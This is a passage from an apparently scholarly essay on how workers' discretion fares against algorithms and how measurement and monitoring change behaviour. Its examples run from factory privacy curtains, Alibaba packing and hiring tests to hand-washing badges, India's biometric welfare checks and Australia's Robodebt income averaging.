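The gain is about 11.5 percent of the curtained lines' earlier output. Estimates that allow for lasting differences between lines are lower, around 7 or 8 percent. Bernstein describes a gain as large as 10 to 15 percent.

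Output may have risen simply because the workers thought someone was studying them. The night shift believed the curtains were there for something the day shift was doing, yet its output rose even more than the day shift's. This is some evidence against that explanation, though crews swapped between days and nights about once a month, so the same people worked both shifts.

The students saw some of the ways the workers used their privacy. The software on the lines was in English, which most operators couldn't read, so they used to wait for an engineer whenever an error message appeared. Soon after the curtain went up, operators on one line copied down the messages. The line leader's assistant got them translated and posted the translations beside the computer. Operators could then fix simple faults themselves. They also learned their neighbors' jobs, so they could move to wherever work was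 piling up.

Operators credited the gain about equally to three changes: they could adjust the line when something went wrong, try new ideas, and work with fewer interruptions and less need to hide. The last has little to do with practical knowledge, because anyone works faster without visitors picking up the parts. If the operators were right, the other two account for about two-thirds of the gain.

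The experiment covered only two production lines in one factory. Bernstein could not take the curtains down to see whether output fell again, because the busy season had begun and the lines then changed products. The experiment also didn't test discretion directly, since the official rules stayed the same on every line. Workers on the lines without curtains also broke those rules when nobody was looking, so strict enforcement might have reduced output by more than the difference between the two groups.

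### Packing boxes at Alibaba

The phone workers' secret methods helped overall, but departures from a routine can also slow work down. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, studied warehouses of the Chinese company Alibaba, where workers received instructions from software on which box to use for an order and how to pack it. Workers departed from the instructions for 5.8 percent of packages, which increased packing time on average.

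Sun and colleagues think there are two kinds of departure. In an information deviation, the worker uses information the software lacks to find a better solution. She might see that a soft item will squash into a gap. In a complexity deviation, the worker can't or won't carry out the instruction exactly, perhaps because everything fits only if she turns one item on its side. So the average doesn't show that workers were wrong each time.

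Even a complexity deviation can be useful to the firm. The software was designed to minimize wasted space in the box, with little allowance for how hard its instructions were to follow. A worker who struggles with a small box and then fetches a larger one loses time that the software did not count.

The researchers trained a model to predict when workers were likely to switch to a larger box, and changed the instructions for those packages in advance. Alibaba randomly assigned orders to the new software or the old. Among packages for which the model predicted a likely switch, workers switched to a larger box 23.8 percent of the time with the new software and 29.5 percent with the old. Average packing time for these packages fell by 4.5 percent.

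This is a good example of refitting, but it only partly supports the view that workers know better. The model had to predict what a worker would do, and it could do that whether or not she was right. If the new instruction is simply to use a larger box, the firm also has to weigh the time saved against the cost of bigger parcels.

### Keeping car parts that the software would drop

Kesavan and Kushwaha's *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* reports that overrides were more clearly harmful on average at a retailer of replacement car parts. Software recommended removing certain parts from stores, and the company's merchants could override it to keep them. The experiment covered 4,397 parts and 2,815 stores. For each part, the retailer followed the software in a random 15 percent of the stores involved and let the merchants decide in the rest.

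The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 percent overall. They raised profits for parts whose sales were still growing but lowered them for mature parts and those in decline.

A likely explanation is that the software has little sales data when a part is new. A merchant may know that a popular car is nearing the age when a certain pump fails, while the sales records show only a few pumps sold so far. For a part that has been on sale for years, the records contain most of what the merchant knows.

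The average is therefore a poor basis for a general rule. A retailer with many new products might find that overrides help overall, even if its merchants are no better than these. At this company, letting merchants override the software only for growing products would probably have earned more than either allowing all overrides or banning them.

### Hiring against a test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) examines managers who overruled a job test. The data came from 15 firms hiring for the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call center work. Applicants answered an online questionnaire about their skills and personality, and software rated them green (the best), yellow or red. Managers saw the ratings but could hire whomever they liked.

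The firms mainly wanted people to stay. The median worker left after 99 days, and the first weeks were paid training. The firms introduced the test in different places at different times, and workers hired with its help stayed about 25 percent longer, so the test did contain useful information.

Managers still often hired a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one was available. To compare managers who faced different applicants, Hoffman and colleagues calculated an exception rate:

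$$E=\frac{h_Y u_G+h_R(u_G+u_Y)}{E_{\max}}$$

Here *h* is the number of applicants of a color whom the manager hired, and *u* is the number left unhired. G, Y and R stand for green, yellow and red. *E*<sub>max</sub> is the most exceptions possible with the same applicants and the same number of hires. Suppose three greens and two yellows apply for two jobs, and the manager hires one of each. The manager has passed over two greens to hire a yellow, which makes two exceptions. Hiring both yellows would have meant passing over three greens for each, or six exceptions, so the exception rate is two-sixths, or one-third. The average rate in the data was 22 percent.

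After the firms introduced the test, 445 managers made 91,000 hires from about 400,000 applicants. Workers hired by managers with a one standard deviation higher exception rate stayed 6 to 7 percent less time, which is about a week for a typical worker.

The study was not a randomized trial, and the researchers couldn't see job offers. A manager who hired a yellow applicant only after every green applicant had declined would therefore appear to have ignored the test. The result still held when Hoffman and colleagues kept only cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where managers were less likely to run out of willing green applicants.

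They also looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over for someone with a lower rating but who were hired there in a later month. If managers had good reasons for their exceptions, the people they chose first should have stayed longer. But greens passed over for a red stayed about 14 percent longer than the red, and yellows about 12 percent longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed 4 percent longer than the yellow, a difference too uncertain to rely on. The evidence against the managers' exceptions is therefore strongest where they hired applicants with the lowest rating.

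Hoffman and colleagues had hourly output for 62,427 workers and found no sign that managers chose people who would leave sooner but work faster, although the estimates were imprecise. They warn that managers' judgment may be worth more in skilled jobs. The managers in the study also didn't usually supervise the people they hired, so they would have found it hard to learn from their mistakes. The test's developers, by contrast, had chosen its questions by comparing people's answers with how they later did at work.

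### A contest to imitate drivers

A firm that thinks its workers know something useful can try to build that knowledge into its software. Amazon and MIT tried this in 2021 with a public contest in planning delivery routes. According to MIT News' *Last-mile routing research challenge awards $175,000 to three winning teams*, drivers often leave the mathematically best route because they know which roads are difficult in heavy traffic and where they can park.

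According to a University of Waterloo page, the stated goal of the 2021 Amazon routing challenge was to find tours close to those of experienced Amazon drivers, whereas the best answer in an ordinary routing problem is the shortest or quickest tour. *2021 Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge Data Set* (2022) describes the 9,184 routes released for the contest, which drivers completed in five metropolitan areas in 2018. Contestants trained their programs on 6,112 of them.

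To see how a program can learn from such routes, suppose that the quickest route takes 60 minutes of driving and crosses from one neighborhood to another six times. An experienced driver takes 64 minutes but crosses only twice, because she finishes one neighborhood before starting the next. A contestant could capture this habit by giving each route a cost

$$C=t+\lambda z$$

where *t* is the driving time in minutes, *z* is the number of crossings and λ is a penalty for each crossing. The driver's route has the lower cost if 64 + 2λ is less than 60 + 6λ, which is true for any λ above 1. With a penalty of 2 minutes, her route costs 68 and the quickest route costs 72. The contestant would try different penalties and keep the one that best reproduced the drivers' routes.

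The program now reproduces the habit without a record of the reason for it. The driver may avoid crossings because parking is hard to find, or because of how someone loaded her van. If the loading changes, she can change her route the same morning, but the program will keep penalizing crossings until someone fits it to newer routes. Some of the habits may come from earlier software, if drivers had been following its suggestions.

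A contest that scores routes by how closely they match drivers' routes can't show that the drivers' routes are better. To find out, Amazon would have to send some vans on routes that imitate the drivers' and others on the quickest routes, then compare working hours and missed deliveries.

This kind of refitting may not help the drivers either. A program that has learned an experienced driver's routes lets newcomers use much of what she knows, which makes her easier to replace, as Braverman would have predicted.

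### When discretion helps

Hoffman and colleagues give a simple model of the trade-off. Let *a* be what an applicant is worth to the firm, and let *b* be anything else that attracts the manager, such as a shared hobby or a mistaken first impression. The manager hires as if the applicant were worth

$$U=(1-k)a+kb$$

where *k* is the weight he puts on the wrong things. He also can't observe *a* directly, and sees only a signal *s* that equals *a* plus some random error. Discretion is most useful to the firm when the error is small and *k* is close to zero.

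A person with no bias at all can still do harm by relying too much on what she knows. Suppose the routing program expects a stop to take *m* minutes and the driver expects it to take *s*. Under the same assumptions about random error, the best estimate is

$$\hat a=m+\frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}(s-m)$$

Here σ<sub>a</sub>² measures how far actual times vary around the program's estimate, and σ<sub>ε</sub>² measures how far the driver's guesses vary around the actual times. If the program's estimate is 3 minutes, the driver's is 5, and both are equally unreliable, the best estimate is 4. Replacing the program's estimates with the driver's would not improve the firm's forecasts on average, but averaging the two would halve the average squared error. So a firm can find that overrides don't help even when its workers have useful knowledge.

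How much a person can add depends partly on what the software is missing. The merchants did best with new products, for which there was little data. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of research at a large retailer, similarly reports that managers improved forecasts by overriding the model when sales history was short or conditions were very uncertain. In *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, Revilla, Saenz and colleagues (2023) also expect uncertainty and the forecast's time horizon to matter.

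Software can also make mistakes that any person would notice. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca's *Believing in Analytics* mentions automatic pricing that followed competitors' prices until a textbook cost $23 million. An employee who usually set worse prices than the software could still be worth having if she caught that error.

Conditions can also change faster than the software allows for. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* reports managers' complaints that a system for allocating staff recommended cuts after a brief dip in packages and moved workers away from urgent areas. These are plausible mistakes for a system without direct information from the floor. But the managers were also losing authority to it, which may have given them another reason to complain, and the newsletter gives no figures on whether warehouses ran better when managers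 ignored it.

People need feedback to find out when they are wrong. The phone workers made about 2,400 devices per shift, and behind the curtain they put their actual output on screens where everyone could see it, so a bad idea would show up within hours. A hiring manager who picks the wrong person may not find out for months, if at all.

People may also need time before they use discretion at all. *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* describes a pharmacy chain that let local managers set prices. The managers waited two months before they started, and then tended to raise the prices of drugs that were already expensive. A two-month trial would have shown almost nothing about how they used this authority.

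Finally, people must want roughly what the firm wants. The research at the large retailer found that overrides made results worse when managers were under pressure from others in the business or had the wrong incentives. Incentives other than bonuses can also work. The phone workers earned nothing extra from faster methods, but they had reasons to meet the factory's targets because they wanted easier work, fewer complaints from managers and the satisfaction of beating other lines.

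These conditions tend to occur together, so it is hard to say which matters most. The phone workers knew the job well, saw results quickly and had reason to want higher output. The hiring managers got little feedback and may also have had little private information. An experiment could separate these two explanations by showing a random half of hiring managers how long their past hires had stayed. If their exceptions improved, lack of feedback was probably part of the problem.

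The benefit of discretion also depends on what the firm would do without it. Columbia Business School describes an analysis of a company whose sales staff could adjust prices locally. If head office had used the information it already had to set a separate price for each market, profits might have been up to 27 percent higher than they were with local discretion. This is an estimate, and no experiment tested it, but it suggests that discretion can look valuable because it makes up for a crude central rule, and may lose some of that value when the rule improves.

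Firms can allow some human overrides and block others. In an experiment by Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues on 32,000 products in 12 countries, the company blocked some human price changes that an algorithm predicted would do relatively badly. A firm could use this method to keep the best human decisions and drop the worst, but this could block a good decision if the algorithm lacks the information the person acted on.

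### Skill over several years

These studies compared software or official methods with people who already knew the work, and none followed people's skills over several years. Over a longer period, a firm that enforces its routines may also lose the skill that made it worthwhile to let workers use their own judgment.

The phone factory shows how this could happen. New workers learned the shortcuts from the people next to them, and few of the shortcuts were written down where managers could find them. Fewer than half the operators on the lines in the study came back after the Chinese New Year holiday that followed the experiment. If managers had been able to enforce the official methods for a year, many of the workers who knew better methods would have left without teaching them to anyone. Output wouldn't have recovered at once if managers had then relaxed the rules.

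Such a loss could also mislead the firm. As experienced people left, the remaining workers would make worse decisions when they overrode the software. A manager looking at the latest figures would conclude that the company had been right to restrict overrides, even if the restrictions had caused the decline. To test for this, a firm could leave workers at randomly chosen sites free to override the software for several years. It could then switch the software off for a day at every site and compare how well people coped.

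## Do people change, or only perform for the measure?

If the delivery firm switches off the driver's countdown, it can measure how much of her new speed remains. The share of the change that lasts is

$$\text{retention}=\frac{\text{after}-\text{before}}{\text{during}-\text{before}}$$

Suppose the driver's stops took 5 minutes before the countdown and 3 minutes during it. If they take 5 minutes again afterward, retention is 0, and she was performing for the measure. If they still take 3 minutes, retention is 1. If they take 6 minutes, retention is −0.5, because she is now slower than she was before the firm tried to speed her up.

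Even a retention of 1 wouldn't show that she now wants short stops. She may hurry out of habit, or suspect that the firm is still timing her. To find out what she wants, the firm could offer her a choice between two rounds at the same pay, one with time to talk. Researchers have sometimes measured retention, but they have offered this kind of choice much less often.

### Classifications that change the people in them

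The philosopher Ian Hacking argued that people, unlike trees, can react to what experts call them. Experts define a kind of person, the people they describe change how they behave or see themselves, and the experts then have to revise the description. Hacking called this a looping effect. His best-known example is multiple personality, which American psychiatrists began to diagnose much more often in the 1970s. In "Making Up People" (2006), he wrote that patients at first had two or three personalities. Within a decade the average was 17, and clinicians came to expect such numbers.

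Looping mixes refitting with reshaping, because the experts keep correcting a description that is also changing the people it describes. The example doesn't show what changed in the patients, though. A patient who reported more personalities because her therapist found them interesting had changed how she expressed herself, which is a much smaller change than coming to live as several people. Hacking thought the diagnosis had created a new way to be a person and skeptics blamed suggestion by therapists, but the case notes would be the same under either explanation.

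A label can affect people who don't understand it. Hacking's *The Social Construction of What?* (1999) discusses children with severe autism, who may know nothing of the diagnosis even though the adults around them treat them in light of it.

The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied a case with better records, the rankings of American law schools in the magazine U.S. News & World Report. In "Rankings and Reactivity" (2007), they use the word reactivity for the way people change what they do because someone is measuring them. One mechanism they describe is the self-fulfilling prophecy. Surveys of academics, lawyers and judges made up 40 percent of a school's score, but nobody knows all the schools well, so respondents may rely on last year's ranking. The other is commensuration, which means putting different qualities on one scale. A school that trains lawyers for small towns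 then counts as simply worse than one that sends graduates to Wall Street.

Some of the schools' responses changed only the record. Schools gave unemployed graduates temporary jobs around the date of the count, or moved applicants with low test scores into part-time programs that the ranking ignored. Other responses changed how the schools operated. Schools shifted scholarship money from students who needed it to students with high scores, and career offices used time they could have spent advising students to track down graduates for the employment figures.

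The evidence on whether rankings change what people want is more ambiguous. Administrators who thought the rankings were meaningless still felt proud or ashamed of their school's position. But a dean may dread a fall in the rankings only because applicants and donors will react to it. In 2022 Yale and Harvard stopped giving the magazine data for its law school ranking, and Yale's dean said that the ranking discouraged need-based aid and public-interest careers. So after three decades of rankings, she could still appeal to a standard that didn't come from the magazine. However, Yale had been first every year and had less to lose than most schools.

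### Caste in the Punjab census

In 1900, the British colonial government passed the Punjab Alienation of Land Act to try to stop moneylenders from acquiring peasants' land. The Act listed certain castes as agricultural and restricted them from selling land to anyone outside the list, which made belonging to a listed caste valuable.

In "Identity-Based Policies and Identity Manipulation" (2015), the economist Guilhem Cassan used colonial censuses to test whether the recorded size of a caste changed more after the act when people had more to gain from claiming to belong to it. The castes that the act favored grew in ways that births and deaths could not easily explain, and he concluded that people had changed the caste they reported.

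This is good evidence of a change in the record, and probably in how people expressed their identity too, since somebody in each household had to give the census taker an answer. The census gave nobody the right to buy land, so families may have been keeping up the new identity beyond the land office, perhaps because a claim is easier to defend if neighbors have heard it before.

A census entry can't show whether a family that changed its recorded caste married into the new one or followed its customs. In Scott's example of Batavia, people did come to live by an official label, but that label came with separate courts and schools. To show that this also happened in Punjab, a historian would need marriage records, or a district where the law no longer mattered and families could return to their old caste without losing anything.

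### Presenting oneself to an AI

The experiments by Goergen and colleagues, in which people described themselves as more analytical to an AI than to a human assessor, show much more clearly what changed. The 12 studies had 13,342 participants. One study included a group who described how they approach tasks without being told of any assessment, and they averaged 5.42 on the seven-point scale. Those expecting a human assessor scored 0.18 higher, and those expecting an AI scored 0.43 higher. People therefore perform for human assessors too, but the shift was more than twice as large for an AI.

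In another study, participants who wanted a place in a research pool ranked eight of their own attributes, four of them analytical, knowing that the ranking would decide whether they got in. The ranks of the four analytical attributes add up to a number from 10 (the most analytical) to 26, where 18 means no preference either way. The median was 16 for people who expected an algorithm to judge them and 18 for those who expected a person. Goergen and colleagues count this as behavior because the choice had consequences. But participants were still describing themselves, so in the terms used here it is a change of expression.

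The strongest reason to think the change was shallow is that a short writing exercise could remove it, which would be unlikely if people had really changed how they think. In a later study, the researchers asked some participants to write down why their expectations about the algorithm might be wrong. These participants then ranked themselves much as people facing a human judge did. In a further study, the researchers told participants that it was a misjudgment to think algorithms ignore emotion and intuition, and asked them to write down a reason why. This group presented itself as slightly less analytical than people facing a human.

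Changes in how people describe themselves can still matter a great deal. If an employer accepted only people who scored above 6 on the analytical scale, 27 percent of participants would pass with an AI assessor but not with a human one. Some of them would then have jobs that reward analytical work, and might come to fit the description they gave. Goergen and colleagues did not follow participants long enough to see whether this happens.

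### Hand washing with a badge, and after

Nurses and other hospital staff usually want to protect their patients, yet often skip hand washing. *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring* (Staats, Dai and colleagues, 2015) studied 71 hospital units where staff wore radio badges. The system recorded when a caregiver entered a room and whether she used the soap or sanitizer dispenser. The data covered three and a half years and more than 20 million occasions when someone should have washed their hands. Units started monitoring at different times, which allowed much the same comparison as in the restaurant study.

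Hand-washing compliance rose from about 40 percent to about 55 percent on average, according to RFID Journal's *Researchers Say RFID-Related Process Improvements Require Managerial Commitment* (2016). Staff changed their conduct at least by using the dispenser more often, though the badges could not measure how well they washed. UCLA Anderson Review's *Hospital Hand-Washing* reports no change among workers who did not get a badge. Units with higher compliance beforehand gained more, so the badges worked best where staff already had a habit or norm of washing.

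Dispenser use kept rising until the 20th month and then declined. After three years it was back to the level of the first month with badges, still well above the level before badges.

Nine units stopped the monitoring, and Staats and colleagues found that compliance there fell below its original level. RFID Journal gives 46 percent before the badges and 44 percent after. If these units had reached the overall average of 55 percent in between, retention was

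$$\frac{44-46}{55-46}\approx-0.22$$

The size of the drop is uncertain. UCLA Anderson Review reports that dispenser use in such units fell from 35 times per bed per day before the study to 28.4 after monitoring ended, which would be a much larger drop. But it also gives 28.4 as the average before tracking began, so one of the two uses of that figure may be a mistake. In all the accounts, the improvement did not last.

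A popular explanation is crowding out, in which outside pressure replaces a person's own motive, leaving them with neither once the pressure ends. A nurse who used to wash her hands for her patients' sake starts washing because of the badge, and has less reason to wash when the badge is gone. If this is right, the system weakened her original motive without creating a lasting new one. But Hengchen Dai, one of the researchers, says in WashU's *What studying hand-washing is teaching about compliance* that "we do not have the data to get into the underlying psychology".

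There are other explanations. Staff may have taken the end of monitoring as a sign that managers no longer cared about hand washing. Hospitals also chose when to stop, typically after about a year, when the budget ran out. A unit short of money may also have been short of nurses, and busy nurses wash less. Asking staff before and after monitoring how much they cared about hand hygiene would have given some evidence on crowding out, although people may exaggerate how much they care.

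A smaller study in an intensive care unit in São Paulo, *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance*, suggests that the kind of observer also matters. Electronic counters recorded 51 percent compliance in one phase with human observers present and 71 percent in another, but 40 percent when the counters ran around the clock with no observer in the room. Staff seem to have washed their hands because a person was watching, and to have largely ignored the counters. Nights and busy periods may explain part of the difference, since the count without observers covered all hours.

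### Performance and stress under monitoring

Hand washing is one narrow act that a sensor can count, and most jobs aren't like that. In *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes*, Ravid, White and colleagues (2022) combined 94 samples totaling 23,461 people. They found no evidence that electronic monitoring improves workers' performance, but they did find that it was associated with more stress.

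*The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) reports a similar result from a separate analysis of 70 samples. The correlation between monitoring and performance was almost zero, at −0.01. For stress it was 0.11 and for job satisfaction −0.10. Squaring the stress correlation shows that monitoring accounts for only about 1 percent of the differences in stress between people. These averages may be too low for real jobs, because laboratory studies seem to find weaker effects than field studies. Monitored workers were also slightly more likely to loaf, waste resources or otherwise break the rules (0.09).

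An average near zero can hide positive and negative effects. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (2020), an earlier version, with fewer samples, of the paper by Ravid and colleagues, estimated that in most settings the correlation between monitoring and performance lay between −0.18 and 0.28. Performance showed no sign of improvement when employers gave no reason for monitoring. Workers had better attitudes when monitoring was open and less invasive, but they found every form of it stressful.

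The hospital result is compatible with this, because Staats and colleagues measured only the act that the badge recorded, whereas a meta-analysis of performance includes much that monitoring may miss or displace. A nurse who washes their hands more often could have less time for other work. Performing for an observer can even reduce output, as it did when the Chinese phone workers dropped their faster methods whenever a manager came near.

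Stress is not one of the four things that can change when someone applies a model to a person. People can suffer it without becoming any more like the model. The meta-analyses also provide little evidence about lasting change, because they compare people who are monitored with people who are not, and don't follow workers after the monitoring ends.

### Teaching an AI to be fair

In the experiments reported in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024), a change in behavior outlasted its cause. Participants played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything, so a player who cares only about money should accept any offer above zero, but many people refuse offers they consider unfair.

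WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* describes five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 people and payouts of $1 to $6. The researchers told some participants that their answers would train an AI to play the game they were playing. These participants held out for a fair share more often, even though it cost them money. They did this whether or not they stood to benefit from the AI they were training.

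This is conduct, since the participants gave up real money, though not much. It is also the reverse of the RLHF experiments in which researchers trained people to match a model. Here people changed their choices to change the model, and a developer would have been wrong to treat those choices as their ordinary behavior.

When the participants played again, the researchers told them that their choices would no longer train anything. Those who had trained the AI still refused unfair offers more often. Treiman and colleagues think these participants had formed a habit. Some may also have wanted to be consistent, or doubted that the training had stopped.

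The training may also have changed what participants wanted, but the game can't establish that. Most of them probably preferred fair splits already, and the training gave them a reason to pay for one. If it had made them care more about fairness in general, they should also have behaved differently in some other task, such as dividing money with a stranger who could not refuse.

The two studies differ in too many ways to show that changes last when people make them for their own purposes, as these players did, and fade when an employer imposes them, as in the hospitals. The players had made a few dozen low-stakes decisions at most, while the nurses had worn badges for months in an exhausting job.

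### When the measure becomes the goal

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen has the most developed account of how measurement could change what people want. In "Value Capture" (2024), he describes a process with three steps:

1. A person has values that are rich, subtle or still developing.
2. She enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number.
3. The simplified version comes to dominate her own reasoning about what to do.

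Someone may buy a step counter to get healthier and end up pacing her kitchen at midnight to reach 10,000 steps. A student who came to university out of curiosity may choose courses to protect her grade average. Such behavior is value capture only if the person treats the number as what matters when she decides what to do, even with no prize attached, so pacing the kitchen just to win a bet would not count.

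Nguyen thinks numbers displace people's other values because numbers are clear and easy to justify to others. His main objection is that people who adopt them stop working out for themselves what their values should be. Institutions design their measures so that strangers can compare and add up results across many places, which requires leaving out whatever depends on context. Legibility also requires this omission, and a person who adopts such a measure as her own goal also accepts the institution's simplification.

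C. Thi Nguyen's book *The Score* (2026) examines why scoring systems are so enjoyable in games and so deadening in institutions. A chess player cares intensely about winning for an hour, then puts the board away and can ask whether the evening was worth it. An employee or student can't set aside a rating so easily when her pay or next job depends on it.

Alasdair MacIntyre's *After Virtue* (1981) has an example that amounts to an objection to Nguyen's account, though it was written decades earlier with a different target. MacIntyre imagines paying a child in candy to play chess, with extra candy for winning. At first she has every reason to cheat if she can get away with it. In time she may come to enjoy the analysis and the competition, and then cheating would defeat her own purpose. A crude reward would have led her to a richer value, which is the opposite of value capture. Someone with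 a step counter might likewise discover that she loves walking. So Nguyen's three steps describe one possible outcome, and philosophy alone can't show how common it is.

Some experimental evidence doesn't fit either story neatly. Jordan Etkin's "The Hidden Cost of Personal Quantification" (2016) reports six experiments in which people did things such as walking, reading or coloring in shapes. Measuring an activity led people to do more of it, but could also reduce their enjoyment and make them less likely to continue afterward. Etkin's explanation is that counting draws attention to output and makes a pleasant activity feel like work.

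Less enjoyment is closer to a change in wants than anything the hospital badges recorded. But the experiments were short, and they found that people liked the activity less, not that they had become attached to the number. Value capture predicts that people will keep pursuing the number even when it gets in the way of what they first cared about. Researchers could test this by offering people who have worn step counters for a year a choice between a pleasant short walk and a dull long one, on a day when only they will see their step count. If someone bought the counter to enjoy the outdoors more and now regularly picks the dull walk, their wants may well have changed.

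## Does the outcome depend on who can refuse?

Someone who dislikes her step counter can leave it in a drawer, but a nurse can't do that with a badge her hospital requires. Two of Scott's four conditions for disaster, an authoritarian state and a weak civil society, concern people's ability to say no. If that ability matters as much as he thinks, similar techniques should do well where the rules let people refuse and badly where they don't.

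People can refuse a model's decision in several ways. Suppose the delivery firm's app fails to record some of a driver's stops and cuts her bonus. She has a fallback if a paper log signed by her customers counts instead. She has an appeal if someone must reconsider the decision and can reverse it. She has an exit if she can take another job without losing much.

### Fingerprints for wages and for grain

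Two Indian states began checking the fingerprints of people collecting welfare benefits, and the same three economists studied both. In each state, a lottery decided which subdistricts got the new system first, so the economists could compare those subdistricts with the ones still waiting.

*Building State Capacity* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2016) covers 157 subdistricts of Andhra Pradesh with 19 million people. The state introduced smartcards to pay pensions and the wages of people on a rural public works scheme. Previously, the official who recorded the work also handled the wages, so he could report work that nobody had done and keep the money. With the smartcards, a bank's local agent checked a worker's fingerprint and paid her in her village.

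Leakage is the share of a benefit that the government pays out but the intended recipients never receive. Earnings from the works scheme rose by 24 percent while government spending on it did not change. Leakage from the scheme fell by 41 percent, from about 31 percent of spending to 18, and leakage from pensions fell by 47 percent. Workers also got their wages six to ten days sooner. The researchers found no sign that the cards shut people out. The share of households that had worked on the scheme rose by 7 percentage points, apparently because officials who could no longer invent work provided real work instead.

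After two years, only about half of payments used the cards, which the state never made compulsory. A later review, *Integrating Biometric Authentication in India's Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2022), adds that when a scan failed, an agent could take the fingerprint on paper or a trusted local official could vouch for the person.

From 2016, customers at Jharkhand's subsidized grain shops had to match their fingerprint to Aadhaar, India's national biometric ID. On its own, this did not reduce leakage, which stayed at about 20 percent. The machine could confirm that a customer was present, but the dealer could still give her less grain than she was due. When the checks began, about 23 percent of recipients had not linked their Aadhaar number to their ration card, and these recipients lost about a tenth of their benefits. The official fallback was a password sent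 by text message, which was of little use to people without a phone.

In July 2017 the state began using the machines' records to decide how much grain to send. A dealer who normally received 100 kilograms a month but recorded sales of only 70 would get 70 the next month. In the first month, the value of the rice and wheat the state sent fell by 31 percent. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that 70 percent of this cut was a fall in leakage and 30 percent came out of legitimate recipients' rations. So for every 100 rupees' worth of grain the state used to send, leakage fell by about 22 rupees and legitimate recipients lost about 9.

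The state made the problem worse by also deducting the grain dealers should have had left over from the previous eight to ten months. Dealers had diverted much of it or let it spoil, and they passed the shortage on to their customers. The share of households that got no rice or wheat rose by 10 percentage points. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) estimates that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate recipients lost access at some point during the reforms. After dealers and recipients complained, the state suspended the deductions and later brought them back in a milder form.

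Jharkhand also cancelled ration cards that it believed belonged to people who did not exist. In a survey by the same economists, close to 88 percent of the cancelled cards belonged to genuine households, according to The Wire, an Indian news site. The state said it had also removed nearly 300,000 names from its pension rolls. The Wire's *In Jharkhand’s Kunti, Mandatory Aadhaar for Pension Has Excluded the Most Vulnerable* reports that the state would not publish the list, so outsiders could not easily check how many of the people removed were real pensioners.

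### What else differed between the two states

It is tempting to credit the fallback in Andhra Pradesh for the better result, but the two reforms differed in many other ways.

| | Andhra Pradesh | Jharkhand |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | Wages and pensions | Subsidized grain |
| Who handed it over | New local agents, working for a bank | The same shopkeepers as before |
| Technology | Smartcards that worked offline | Mostly online checks against Aadhaar |
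| Fingerprint check | Optional | Compulsory |
| Fallback | Paper fingerprints or a local official's word | A password sent by text message |
| Speed | Three to five years | Over 90 percent of shops within six months |
| Rank for governance among 19 states | 3rd | 17th |
| Main aim | Better service for recipients | Savings for the government |

Muralidharan and colleagues think the aims mattered most. Both states reduced leakage, but in Andhra Pradesh the recovered money went to recipients, while in Jharkhand the government kept it. They attribute Andhra Pradesh's slow rollout and generous fallbacks to its aim. They doubt that technology or administrative capacity explains the difference, because online and offline shops in Jharkhand had similar results and the state installed its machines very quickly.

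This is the judgment of people who know both programs well, but the experiments don't test it. They used lotteries to choose which subdistricts got fingerprint checks first. Which state had a good fallback wasn't randomized, so the comparison between the states has only two cases.

A survey in Krishna, a rich district of Andhra Pradesh, removes one of the differences because it too covered grain rations. A village official there could approve a transaction when the technology failed. Two percent of recipients said they had lost rations because of a technical failure, and the problems were usually solved quickly. A state could measure the effect of such a fallback by giving officials this authority in a randomly chosen half of its ration shops.

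A fallback for failed fingerprints also leaves other obstacles in place. In a large national survey in 2019, problems with Aadhaar had kept 1.5 percent of people from their rations, and other problems had kept 3.2 percent from theirs.

The people who most need the power to object also don't always have it. In Andhra Pradesh, officials who had lost a source of illegal income told politicians about broken machines and inconvenienced recipients, and the state's leaders almost scrapped the smartcards. In Jharkhand, activists warned that people were losing their rations, but many officials assumed they were exaggerating because they disliked Aadhaar. The politicians had no good way to tell a self-interested complaint from a true one until researchers surveyed the recipients. In Andhra Pradesh, more than 90 percent of the surveyed recipients who had used the smartcard system preferred it to the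 old one.

### Robodebt and the burden of proof

When the system in Andhra Pradesh failed to recognize someone, the state had to find another way to pay her. Australia did roughly the opposite with Robodebt, an automated scheme that demanded repayment of welfare benefits between 2015 and 2019.

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The welfare department compared the earnings people reported with tax office records, which mostly gave a total for the year. If the two didn't match and the person didn't explain why, the software divided the yearly total evenly across the fortnights and recalculated their benefits.

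A simplified example shows how this could create a debt out of nothing. Suppose the full benefit is $500 a fortnight, and that a person can earn $100 before she loses 50 cents of benefit for each further dollar. For earnings *y* between $100 and $1,100, the benefit is

$$b(y)=500-0.5\,(y-100)$$

A woman earns $1,200 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing. She then loses her job and claims the full benefit for the other half. Her income for the year is 13 × $1,200 = $15,600, an average of $600 a fortnight.

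| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $1,200 | $0 |
| Benefit received | None claimed | $500 |
| Earnings after averaging | $600 | $600 |
| Benefit due on the average | None claimed | $250 |
| Apparent overpayment | $0 | $250 |

The department would demand 13 × $250 = $3,250, although she reported her income correctly and owes nothing. Averaging would have worked if she had earned the same amount every fortnight. But many people claim benefits because their work is irregular, so the method suited claimants poorly.

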